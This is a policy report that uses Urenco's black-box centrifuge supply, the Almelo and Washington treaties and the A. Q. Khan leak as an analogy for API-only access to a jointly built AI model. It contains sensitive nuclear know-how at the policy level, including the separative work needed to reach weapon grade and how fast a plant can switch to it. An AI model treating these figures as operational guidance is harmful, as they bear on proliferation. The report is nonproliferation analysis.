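# Black-box centrifuge supply by Urenco and ETC, and API-only access to a jointly built AI model

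## Uranium enrichment, Urenco and what black-box supply means

Urenco is a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s. It enriches uranium for nuclear power stations with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose design the three governments keep secret because the same machines can enrich uranium for a bomb. Since 1992 the governments have signed treaties that let plants in the United States and France use these centrifuges, on terms meant to keep the design secret from the plants' owners and operators. The industry calls such a plant a black box.

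The question is whether a state will agree to use a strategic technology without access to its contents, and on what terms. Governments may soon face the same question with artificial intelligence, if several of them build a powerful model together and must decide who gets a copy. The centrifuge case covers fifty years of treaties and operating plants, but understanding it requires some knowledge of what enrichment is and which part of it is worth hiding.

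### Enrichment, the centrifuge and the cascade

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, and 0.7% is uranium-235, the only natural material that can sustain a fission chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 2 to 5% uranium-235, and enrichment is the process of raising that share. Ordinary refining does not separate the two isotopes because they are almost identical chemically, so the enrichment processes in use all rely, directly or indirectly, on the difference in mass. These figures come from the European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3099* (2004), the decision that allowed the French company Areva to buy half of Urenco's centrifuge-making subsidiary, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC).

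In a centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride gas fills a thin rotor that spins in a vacuum. The European Commission described rotors one or two metres long and 15 to 20 centimetres across, turning 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute. The spin drives the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Gas circulating along the rotor's length strengthens the effect. One pipe carries off the enriched gas and another the depleted gas, or "tails".

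A single centrifuge does little enrichment. Its separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the tails. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts this factor at 1.2 to 1.5 for a typical centrifuge. Operators therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment step by step and in parallel to raise the quantity. Gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes the gas through porous membranes, has a separation factor of no more than 1.004. A diffusion plant needs about 1,400 stages to reach 3 or 4% uranium-235, while a centrifuge plant may need only 10 to 20.

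The industry measures and sells this effort in separative work units (SWU). The unit is strictly a kilogram, which confuses newcomers, because it counts neither uranium nor energy. It expresses how far a plant has pulled a given quantity of uranium apart into a richer and a poorer portion. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the function behind it:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here x is the share of uranium-235 in a stream. For a quantity P of product, W of tails and F of feed, the separative work is

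P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3%, with tails at 0.25%, a plant uses about 6 kilograms of natural uranium and discards about 5 kilograms as tails. The formula gives 3.8 SWU for this, which is also the European Commission's figure. Lowering the tails to 0.15% reduces the feed to 5.1 kilograms but raises the work to 5.0 SWU. Separative work and natural uranium are therefore partial substitutes, and the best mix depends on their prices.

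A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor needs 100,000 to 120,000 SWU a year. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, or 250 to 300 million kilowatt-hours a year for such a reactor. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, or 5 to 6 million a year. This saving explains the French interest in Urenco's machines, since Areva owned a large, ageing diffusion plant and had no centrifuge of its own ready to replace it.

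### Why governments guard the machine

No physical threshold separates reactor fuel from weapons material. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, a report on Iran's centrifuges, gives the usual definition of weapon-grade uranium as at least 90% uranium-235. By the formula above, producing one kilogram at 90% takes about 208 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 84 from material already at 3%. A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done roughly 60% of the enrichment work.

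A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, so a plant can flush a stage in under an hour and switch from making reactor fuel to making highly enriched uranium within days, as Wood and colleagues explained. They estimated that a centrifuge plant sized for one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. International inspectors cannot physically stop such a switch. Their job is to detect it early enough for other governments to react, and a switch that takes days leaves very little time.

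A government that knows how to build centrifuges could also build a second plant in secret. Such a plant is hard to find because it leaks almost no gas and draws about 160 watts per square metre, much the same as a food-services building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Inspection and treaty promises address misuse of a known plant, while keeping the design secret addresses construction of a hidden one, because a country that can run centrifuges but cannot make them would have none to install there.

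This is one reason design and manufacture are guarded, and there is a commercial reason too. In theory, a centrifuge's output rises in proportion to its length and to the fourth power of the speed at the rotor's rim, though in practice the gain from speed is closer to the square. The top speed depends on the strength of the rotor material relative to its density. Long rotors also have natural bending frequencies, and a rotor that spins at one of them for too long can break apart. Progress has therefore come from better materials and from mechanical know-how that took decades to accumulate. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that the early aluminium and steel machines managed 1 SWU a year or less, and that by 2004 Urenco's carbon-fibre machines were approaching 100. On those figures, fuelling one large reactor takes upwards of 100,000 of the early machines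 and little more than 1,000 of the later ones. The enriched uranium is the same whichever machine made it, so a customer cannot learn any of this know-how from the product.

How much secrecy can still achieve is disputed. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that better access to information and better manufacturing tools should eventually put the necessary skill within reach of even developing countries, and that there is evidence this has already happened for the basic centrifuge of the 1960s. If this is right, black-box supply protects Urenco's commercial lead and keeps others from building a compact, efficient plant, but it does not prevent a patient government from getting the bomb if it is willing to start with crude machines. The argument is weaker for advanced designs. It also leaves open how much time a stolen design can save. Pakistan's programme began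 with drawings that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from Urenco's Dutch operations in the 1970s.

### The Treaty of Almelo and the founding of Urenco

In the 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing a centrifuge. According to the campaign group WISE, the three countries drew up a declaration of principles on joint enrichment in November 1968, and their ministers agreed in London in March 1969 to form a common company. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. Her Majesty's Stationery Office published the English text in *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971).

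Article I gave each of the three governments, or a company it nominated, the right to an equal stake in the joint enterprises. In return, under Article III, no party may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the collaboration. A party that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint enterprise, and may proceed alone only if four months pass without acceptance. It must then offer the results to the joint enterprise in the same way. Patents and know-how from the common research belong to the joint enterprise.

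A Joint Committee with one representative from each government oversees the companies. It takes every decision by unanimous vote, so each government has a veto. It can issue directives that the companies must carry out. Its remit includes the siting of major installations, the classification of secrets and the make-up of the joint enterprises. Article II(5)(d) also gives it authority over the transfer of information outside the three territories, the licensing of that information for use there, and the export of equipment or materials.

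The treaty lets the three governments share a good deal of the technology with outsiders, but only if all of them agree. Article IV forbids a government to pass on information received under the treaty for any purpose outside the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". Article IX allows the three to jointly conclude agreements with other states or international organisations. The later treaties with the United States and France were made this way.

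Under the peaceful-use obligation in Article VI, the governments undertake that no information, equipment or nuclear material from the collaboration will help any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear explosives. That term covers every state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, expressly including parties to the treaty, so it includes West Germany and the Netherlands as well as outside states. It does not include Britain, which already had the bomb. However, the governments also promise that the joint enterprises will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and this promise applies to all customers, including Britain.

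Under an annex on secrecy, a state that receives a classified document may not lower its grading without the consent of the state it came from, and visitors to restricted areas need written accreditation from their own government. If secrets go missing, the government concerned must report the loss without delay, but it alone is responsible for investigation and prosecution. A party may leave the treaty at one year's notice once ten years have passed. Under Article XVII, the articles on weapons, safeguards and secrecy stay in force until the parties have made proper provision to continue the same protections, so leaving does not free a party to use what it knows.

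Urenco was founded in 1971 with three nominated companies as equal shareholders: British Nuclear Fuels, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland and the German firm Uranit. According to Urenco, it had four plants in 2023, at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico, with a combined capacity of 17.6 million SWU a year. At 100,000 to 120,000 SWU per reactor, that would fuel around 150 to 175 large reactors. A quarter of the capacity is in New Mexico, outside the three states that own the secret centrifuge technology.

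### Black-box supply and the levels of access

A black box is a plant that a technology holder provides to a second party, which owns and operates it but may not obtain design information on the critical processes. This definition, the plainest available, comes from a 2005 article in the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel*. The French anti-nuclear network Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire" later reprinted the article in *François Fillon visite l'usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009). Under this arrangement, the recipient has a plant on its own soil and the output from it, but no right to look inside the machines.

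The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its member states' nuclear export controls, has since adopted a general rule very close to this for established enrichment technologies. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains the group's guidelines. Suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, handing over "enabling design and manufacturing technology", and should supply plants only on terms that do not allow the recipient to replicate them. They may share only what regulators or safe operation require. To prevent misuse of the plant itself, suppliers should also seek a binding promise that it will never enrich above 20%, and should design it so that, as far as possible, it cannot. Protecting the technology and limiting enrichment are separate conditions, and a supplier normally wants both.

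In practice, the secrecy is incomplete. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, described "gray" areas in which ETC had shared limited classified information with nuclear regulators and with the workers who assemble centrifuges for installation. Because ETC now holds the design, Urenco's own plants are in principle black boxes even to Urenco.

A country that wants enriched uranium can therefore be in one of three positions, which differ in what it would still have if relations with the supplier broke down.

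**Buying enrichment.** The country sends uranium or money abroad and receives enriched uranium. It has no plant or machines of its own, so if deliveries stop, it has only the fuel it has stockpiled. Buying has worked well for most countries and is often cheaper than building. Wood and colleagues doubted that price would decide the choice. Enrichment makes up about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity, on the European Commission's figures, so a national plant at triple the market price would raise the final cost by less than a tenth. A government worried about being cut off could consider the extra cost worth paying. The market's good record is also limited evidence of how reliable supply would be between unfriendly countries, since suppliers and customers have mostly been friends.

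Under black-box supply, the host has a closed plant on its own territory. Once installed, the machines keep running whether or not the supplier approves of the host's policies. The supplier can no longer stop production at will, but it keeps some hold because it provides replacement machines and expansion, which the host would lose after a quarrel. The host cannot build a second plant from what it has.

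A country that holds the centrifuge design can manufacture centrifuges, improve them, sell them or install them in secret. Only promises and inspection still protect the supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands put themselves in this position in 1970.

A shareholder in an enrichment company can have very little access to its technology. Eurodif, the company behind the old French diffusion plant, had shareholders from several countries, but only the French one, Cogema, had access to the classified technology. When Urenco's shareholders were trying to sell, Hibbs and Rengifo judged it extremely unlikely that new owners would see any of the enrichment technology. The suppliers' guidelines do, however, allow partners in a joint enrichment venture to share the enabling technology among themselves if they choose. The members of a joint venture therefore negotiate which of them will hold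 the secret technology.

Glaser's *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009) examined black-box plants as a basis for new multinational enrichment projects. It concluded that they were a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it, but that suppliers' support was "far from being assured". Glaser also noted that about 80% of the world's nuclear electricity already came from countries with their own enrichment plant or a part in a consortium, so demand for new arrangements was smaller than the diplomatic effort suggested. Among potential hosts, the obstacle is resentment. Wood and colleagues observed that many governments oppose nuclear weapons but also oppose a regime that permanently divides states into those that may hold the technology and those that may not. A black-box plant gives such a government much more than a fuel contract does, but it leaves that division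 in place.

### Weights, API-only access and sealed deployment

In a joint AI project, several governments, or companies they back, pool money, computing power and researchers to train one advanced AI model. The members must decide who may hold the finished model and who may only use it.

The finished model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise, but the weights are computer files that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without permission and train it further, including to remove its safety restrictions.

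Under API-only access, a member never receives the model's weights. An API (application programming interface) lets one computer program send requests to another. The member's software sends a question or task to the supplier's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The supplier can log the requests, refuse some of them, or end the service.

Sealed deployment puts the model on hardware in the member's territory while the weights stay encrypted or otherwise inaccessible to the member. The member may own the building and supply the electricity, and its data can stay in the country. Depending on the design, the model might need regular authorisation from abroad to keep running, or it might run without the supplier's involvement once installed.

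## How centrifuge designs leaked from the Netherlands in the 1970s

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gained access to Urenco's centrifuge designs while working for an engineering firm in Amsterdam. Pakistan later built centrifuges that appear to derive from those designs, and a smuggling network around Khan sold the technology to other countries. The designs leaked from the Netherlands, one of the three states entitled to hold them under the Treaty of Almelo. This happened well before the first black-box treaty, and no foreign host of a Urenco plant was involved.

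### Khan's place in the supply chain

Khan, born in Bhopal in 1936, left Pakistan in 1961 to study in West Berlin and Delft, and took his doctorate in Belgium. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), written for the Transnational Institute, a research and campaigning organisation, traces his Dutch connections. From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked for FDO, a laboratory of the engineering group VMF/Stork. FDO was a subcontractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco never employed Khan directly, and one British MP argued in Parliament that the Dutch authorities were therefore to blame (Hansard, 1979).

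Working for a subcontractor did little to limit what Khan could learn. FDO developed manufacturing techniques for the Dutch centrifuge programme, so its staff dealt with how to make the machines as well as how they worked. According to Slijper, Khan researched explosive welding, which joins metals with a controlled blast, for the piping of the 4-M, an advanced Dutch machine then in development. He also translated technical documents about the G-2, a German design. Because the partners had pooled their research, weak security at a Dutch contractor exposed a German machine too.

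In 1974 Khan's friend Henk Slebos, who had studied metallurgy with him at Delft, became commercial director of another contractor, Explosive Metal Working Holland, which did welding for UCN. Slebos brought samples to FDO, and Khan sometimes took delivery of them. Slebos also kept turning up in places where he had no reason to be. Nico Zondag, who ran the welding firm, said that he dismissed Slebos in 1976 after Urenco's managers had complained three times about his curiosity.

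### The warnings and the Dutch response

Much of what is known about the early warnings concerns Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO. The Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) used the surviving files to reconstruct what he reported and when. Veerman told officials that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and described his suspicions of a foreign colleague to a director's secretary. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he told his manager he was surprised that a foreign colleague was seeing information that he himself had needed security vetting to see. He put this cautiously because the manager was on good terms with Khan.

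Slijper reports that FDO moved Khan to a different post after several incidents, including suspicious behaviour at a nuclear trade fair in Basel in October 1975. Khan went to Pakistan around the end of that year, on what FDO's lawyer later remembered as a holiday, and did not come back.

In September 1976 Veerman detailed his suspicions to the parent company's management, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, present. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph material that was a state secret. According to Veerman, a director asked for the letter and said it would be better to burn it than to let the police have it. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his reports were connected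 to his dismissal.

Veerman later said that the security service and the police had questioned him about thirty times and intimidated him. The Dutch interior ministry found records of three interviews with the security service, one in 1976 and two in the summer of 1979. It found no evidence of misconduct by the state and noted that his recollections had changed over the years. The records still show a gap of nearly three years between the first and second interviews, during which Khan was building Pakistan's programme.

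The BVD also decided not to investigate Slebos. It had learned from Zondag that Slebos had met a Pakistani former fellow student in Basel, but judged that the details did not justify an investigation. Zondag recalled later warning UCN's security staff that Slebos was about to leave for Pakistan with centrifuge drawings in a suitcase. By his account, they suggested that he go along and grab the suitcase. If this is accurate, the people guarding the technology had a specific warning and left Zondag to act on it.

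Britain, which co-owned the secret designs, learned of the breach late. In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to inform London. Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980).

### The findings and the overturned conviction

A working group of several Dutch ministries completed that inquiry in October 1979, and the government sent a public version to parliament in February 1980. Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive of Dutch nuclear history, quotes the inquiry's central finding. The group could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed them to a foreign power. But it considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had thereby saved "considerable" time setting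 up a pilot enrichment plant.

The secret version went further and concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. The radio programme Argos broadcast the passage with this conclusion in January 2005, and Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) reproduces it. Officials had known since July 1979 that what he could gather included parts of the 4-M, which the public version did not mention. The economics minister released the main text in November 2005, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2005). The secret finding covers only what Khan could have collected. The case that he carried it away rests largely on his later requests for more and on the machines that Pakistan built.

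The criminal case against Khan achieved very little. In February 1981 the justice ministry announced an investigation, but it issued no arrest warrant because it saw no chance of extradition. The court gave its judgment on 14 November 1983. SpaceWar, a defence news site, reports that the court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, that the verdict was overturned on a technicality two years later, and that the government chose not to pursue the matter. The case file has since gone missing. Dutch archive inspectors concluded in 2005 that routine destruction was plausible, but could not rule out that somebody had borrowed the file and never returned it.

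Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had pressed the Netherlands not to arrest Khan earlier and not to summon him again in 1985. The claim is believable because Pakistan was then an American ally against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. But the public evidence for it is mainly the word of Lubbers and of Slebos, who had an interest in spreading the blame.

### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

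Pakistan's two main centrifuges are the P-1 and the faster P-2. Slijper traces the P-1 largely to two designs called CNOR and SNOR, and the P-2 to the German G-2. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group against the arms trade, adds that experts consulted by the newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* saw features of the 4-M in parts of the P-1. These links are inferences from resemblance and from Khan's known access, and the link to the 4-M is the least certain. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* (2004), David Albright, a former weapons inspector, said that the P-1 had never been very good, whereas the P-2 "worked like a charm".

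Khan's organisation began by buying parts for Pakistan and gradually started to sell. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) describes how the organisation came to export centrifuges, the means of making them and even designs for nuclear weapons, and attributes this to money, pan-Islamism and Khan's hostility to Western controls. In early 2004 Khan confessed to having sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993. Those dates are too narrow, since a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was seized in October 2003 on its way to Libya with five containers of enrichment equipment.

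The evidence is strongest for Libya, which publicly gave up its nuclear programme two months after the seizure. The evidence for Iran is also good. In January 2004 Dutch ministers acknowledged that the enrichment technology found there appeared to be Urenco technology from the 1970s, though they said they did not know how Iran had obtained it. The case of North Korea is less certain. The same ministers spoke only of "indications" that the technology was there, and Kile (2005), in *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, named only Iran, Libya and "possibly other states". The other evidence is Khan's confession, which no court tested because President Pervez Musharraf quickly pardoned him.

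### What the drawings could not supply

Khan's later behaviour is the best evidence that the stolen knowledge was not enough. His 1977 letter to Veerman shows that he still wanted photographs of secret material a year and a half after leaving. Veerman also said he was offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. A drawing shows a part's shape and dimensions, but an engineer who has made the part knows which step tends to go wrong. Khan had worked on some of these steps himself but needed other people's help with the rest. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) concluded that former teachers and colleagues had helped him, some deliberately and some unwittingly.

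Khan also needed parts and materials that Pakistan could not make. Slebos first flew there in late 1976 and found that, as he put it, "problems came up". He later supplied everything from electronics to construction materials. The Dutch report mentioned the export of 6,500 tubes of a special hard type. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable sent to Washington that September by the US Embassy in The Hague, reported that the embassy had identified the supplier. Hansard (1980) records Dalyell asking what West Germany was doing to stop its industry from exporting inverters, which feed a centrifuge motor with current at the right frequency. According to press reports collected in Public Citizen's *Urenco Limited* (2004), Khan brought home the names of more than 100 Western firms able to equip a centrifuge plant.

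FDO itself may have been one of the suppliers. Its former lawyer recalled that prosecutors had investigated the firm for sending components to Pakistan at Khan's request. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, an index of documents released under Dutch freedom-of-information law, lists a summary of FDO's dealings with Pakistan among the annexes to the 1979 report. Pakistan depended on imports for decades, and when it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, three shipments for the country were waiting at Amsterdam's airport.

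Iraq's experience also suggests that drawings alone were not enough. According to a December 1990 *Nuclear Fuel* article cited by Public Citizen, Iraq had an early Urenco design, but an expert who had seen the design said mass production was years away. Libya was buying equipment by the container, which it probably would not have done if drawings had been enough.

After a centrifuge design is stolen, other governments have years to interfere by stopping shipments and prosecuting suppliers, but they would have far less to interrupt after the theft of an AI model's weights. The Dutch made poor use of those years. Slebos was caught exporting illegally in 1983, but he was only fined and continued to trade with Pakistan. The law was part of the difficulty, since by his account many of the goods he shipped were "not forbidden to deal in". The theft also saved Pakistan having to find out for itself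 which designs worked, which presumably accounts for much of the "considerable" time that the Dutch inquiry referred to.

### Contractors after Khan

In December 1979 the Dutch prime minister, Dries van Agt, assured Thatcher that "everything possible was being done to prevent a repetition", according to Hansard (1979). The next known leak came through West Germany. Bruno Stemmler, a centrifuge expert who had worked for MAN Technologien, a German supplier to Urenco, said he saw blueprints resembling Urenco's first-generation machine on a visit to Iraq in 1988. He claimed not to know how they had got there. German investigators suspected him and another former MAN employee of passing on the know-how, Public Citizen reports, and in 1999 a German court convicted a third man, Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former senior technician in the Urenco centrifuge programme, of treason.

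Both leaks came through people whose work inside a member state gave them access to the design. A black-box clause would not have stopped either, because it binds the host country. The clause is still useful in a smaller way, since Urenco's machines can spread to new countries without a matching rise in the number of people who understand them. But it does not change the access that the original designers, manufacturers and subcontractors have, and they are the people most worth recruiting for anyone who wants the design.

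The later reforms did address insiders. Hibbs and Rengifo report that since at least the mid-1990s the Almelo states have shared a common data-protection system, backed by their counter-intelligence and police services. A security working group now reviews information security with ETC's management and reports to a committee of the three governments and France. The Khan affair also left the Dutch more cautious than their partners. In 2013, when Urenco's shareholders wanted to sell, the Netherlands asked that the governments have the right to dismiss directors who exposed the company to proliferation risks. Prospective buyers and officials in the other two countries objected that such powers would deter buyers.

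Hibbs and Rengifo judged the protections "relatively robust", and the thefts they mention date from the 1970s and 1980s. That is encouraging, but the lack of later known thefts is weaker evidence here than it would be elsewhere, because details of a leak can stay secret for decades. The Dutch public learned only in 2005 that Khan had had access to the 4-M, three decades after he left Amsterdam.

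## The plant in New Mexico and the agreements with the United States

The United States was the first country outside the Treaty of Almelo to agree on terms for using Urenco's centrifuges. It already had nuclear weapons, so its use of the centrifuges could not create a new nuclear-armed state. The agreements deal mostly with secrecy, commercial use and keeping the uranium out of weapons.

### From Louisiana to Eunice

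The project began in 1989 with a plan for a plant in Louisiana, which Urenco and American companies would own through a joint venture, Louisiana Energy Services (LES). LES needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the NRC could not judge the machine's safety without design information it was not allowed to see. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands therefore signed a short agreement with the United States on 11 April 1990, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1990). Article I let Urenco give LES any secret and commercially sensitive information it needed to obtain licences or otherwise prepare to build and run the plant. The agreement lasted one year, and the parties extended it in April 1991 while they negotiated a fuller one.

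They signed that fuller agreement, the Washington Agreement, on 24 July 1992. It covers the construction and operation of the plant as well as the licensing. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, printed it in three languages as *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland en het Verenigd Koninkrijk* (1992). Germany approved it in a law of October 1994, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994).

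LES never built the plant in Louisiana. It considered Tennessee before New Mexico, and the NRC's project record, *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*, lists meetings in Trousdale, Smith and Macon counties there in late 2002. In September 2003 LES announced that it had chosen Lea County, New Mexico, a choice Urenco attributes to "overwhelming community support". LES applied for a licence that December and received it on 23 June 2006.

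The ownership of LES changed at about the same time. In 2005 Urenco's partners in LES were the reactor company Westinghouse and three electricity companies, Exelon, Entergy and Duke Power. Urenco bought out Westinghouse shortly before the NRC issued the licence, and the other three left afterwards. Urenco, a foreign company, is now the sole owner of the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, which also uses foreign machines. When the NRC reviewed the Westinghouse sale, it found that LES still met the American rules on foreign ownership, control and influence.

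Construction near Eunice started in December 2006, production in June 2010 and deliveries in March 2012. LES had applied for a capacity of 3 million SWU a year, and in 2008 it announced an expansion to 5.7 million by 2015, but it did not reach that figure. Urenco USA (2026) put the capacity at 4.3 million SWU, about a third of American demand. POWER's *DOE Issues $2.7B Orders to Scale Domestic Nuclear LEU and HALEU Enrichment* gave 4.9 to 5 million, and an older Urenco page gave about 5 million for the same 64 cascades. Either the output has fallen as the machines have aged, or the sources count capacity differently.

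Urenco USA is expanding the plant for the first time since 2016, according to Fox (2023) in *Urenco USA taking on expansion project*. The expansion adds eight cascades with 700,000 SWU in an existing building. In October 2026, The Vanguard USA's *Urenco USA hits 75% of its New Mexico enrichment expansion* reported that six of the cascades were running and that the last should start in spring 2027. Urenco USA plans to begin building another plant on the same site in 2029, with 2.1 million SWU in up to 24 cascades. It would start up between 2032 and 2036 and bring the total above 7 million SWU. Urenco told POWER, for *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*, that the NRC has licensed the site for up to 10 million SWU.

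In September 2025 the NRC authorised the plant to enrich uranium up to 10% uranium-235. The Vanguard USA's *Urenco USA produces first commercial LEU+ in New Mexico* (2026) reported that the plant had filled its first cylinder of this more enriched uranium by early November 2026.

By the company's figures, an average existing cascade produces about 67,000 SWU a year and a new one about 87,500. The United States has received better equipment over time without learning how to make it. The plant was due to open with TC-12 centrifuges, in halls tall enough for their successor, the TC-21, which is reportedly more than twice as productive. By May 2012 the NRC had reviewed a request to add the TC-21 to the plant's safety analysis.

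### Who may see what

In the American case, the host of the black-box plant includes a regulator, the rest of the federal government, the companies that invested and the people who work at the plant. Different rules govern what each of them may see.

Under Article VIII of the Washington Agreement, secret information about the centrifuges goes first to the NRC, usually by diplomatic bag. The NRC gives it an American security classification and must protect it at least as well as the governments that sent it do. Under Article IX, the three governments must also supply any information and help the American authorities need to protect the secrets under American law. A 1990 American law requires the NRC to hold a formal hearing before licensing an enrichment plant and to inspect the plant before it starts up. The 1990 agreement allowed people outside government to see documents where the licensing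 process required it, under rules against wider disclosure.

The federal government may hold this information, but Article XI forbids it to use anything it obtains under the agreement for purposes that the agreement does not provide for, commercial or otherwise, unless the three governments consent in writing. American officials could therefore study the centrifuge to decide whether it was safe, but could not give their findings to an American competitor. The suppliers have few ways to check that the government complies, so they rely on its good faith, even though it has engineers who can understand the information.

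Urenco most wanted to keep the technology from the American partners. Paul Dawson, an ETC official, told the newsletter *NuclearFuel* in 2005 that the plant would be a black box and that the partners would not get the technology. According to the article, which Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire" reprinted, the "firewalls" that the governments and Urenco had negotiated for the Louisiana project in the 1990s still applied.

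The published treaties do not contain such a ban. The Washington Agreement permits the transfer of centrifuge technology to the joint venture itself, which included the partners. It restricts access by individuals, allowing only people authorised by the NRC or a European security agency to see secret information. The exclusion of the partners must therefore have depended on who received authorisation and on arrangements between the companies. Dawson's statement is good evidence of what Urenco intended, but it does not show that the firewalls worked. After the partners left, the firewalls had no one to exclude.

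On the site, the boundary around the technology separates the staff of the company that makes the centrifuges from the staff of the company that runs them. The NRC reviewed one plan for protecting secret material at LES and another for ETC's American subsidiary, which has its own premises there. It also approved arrangements for European specialists to help with commissioning in 2010 and to continue helping LES staff in 2012. For the current expansion, ETC is installing the centrifuges, while Urenco USA's employees and contractors do most of the other work.

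Keeping to that boundary takes constant effort. Many of the changes to the plant's licence between 2008 and 2012 concerned secret documents, computer systems or the movement of classified parts. In March 2011 the NRC called a closed meeting about "several potential security violations". The outcome of that meeting is not public.

Urenco is the sole owner of the Eunice plant and also owns half of ETC. This makes Eunice a less pure example of black-box supply than the 2005 plan, even though ETC is supposed to keep the centrifuge design from Urenco too.

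### How European data became American secrets

The agreements also had to solve the opposite problem. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of American nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data, by subject, and one of the subjects is the production of enriched uranium. When a European centrifuge runs in New Mexico, its operating speeds, performance figures and failures can therefore become American secrets, even though its European designers know the machine better than anyone in the United States.

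This could have made the plant very hard to support. Engineers in Europe need operating data to diagnose faults and improve the machines, and the Act tightly controls the communication of Restricted Data to other countries. Article II of the Washington Agreement avoids this problem by providing that Urenco's access to the plant's data does not count as communication of Restricted Data under section 144a of the Act. The justification is that the annex is meant to ensure that Urenco receives only information "that is not new to Urenco", so sharing it reveals no secrets. If the plant produced new information, this justification would no longer apply, and sending that information to Europe would require a formal nuclear cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Act.

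An agreed minute attached to the 1992 text also protects Urenco. It confirms that the agreement does not limit Urenco's access to technology it developed and sent to the United States, or restrict the use outside the country of data that Urenco generates outside it. Without the minute, American secrecy rules might have extended to Urenco's work in Europe simply because the same type of machine was running in New Mexico.

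A later treaty, signed in Paris on 24 February 2011 and in force since 31 January 2012, contains the most detailed version of the procedure. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the text as *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America and the Four Governments* (2012). France is the fourth government because Areva owned half of ETC by then. The Paris Agreement covers future plants in the United States that use ETC's centrifuges and belong to Urenco or Areva. It expressly excludes Eunice, which stays under the Washington Agreement.

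Its annex works as follows.

1. The European side prepares a Technology Guide for each plant, which the US government must accept. The guide describes the kinds of secret data that the plant is likely to produce, and gives both an average range and a full possible range for each. It covers malfunctions and what a failed centrifuge might reveal. The suppliers must back it with records from other plants, including the rarest and most extreme incidents, and may add results from prototypes and computer models.
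2. Before any Restricted Data from the plant goes to British, German, Dutch or French nationals, a classifier compares it with the guide. The classifier must be an American citizen whom the NRC has approved, but works for the plant or under contract to it.
3. If data falls outside the guide, the classifier holds it back and refers it through the NRC to the US government. If the government thinks that the data may be new to the suppliers, it consults the European governments without showing them the data. They then have a chance to prove that the suppliers already know it.
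4. The NRC audits the data that has already gone to European nationals, every year or at some other interval, by comparing a broad random sample with the guide.
5. The US government withholds whatever turns out to be new. It also consults the Europeans about whether more such data is likely. If it is, the government must either find a practicable way of screening it out or seek a section 123 agreement.

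The 1992 annex, which governs the Eunice plant, has the same five stages. The wording differs in a few places, mostly because the later treaty covers two rival companies.

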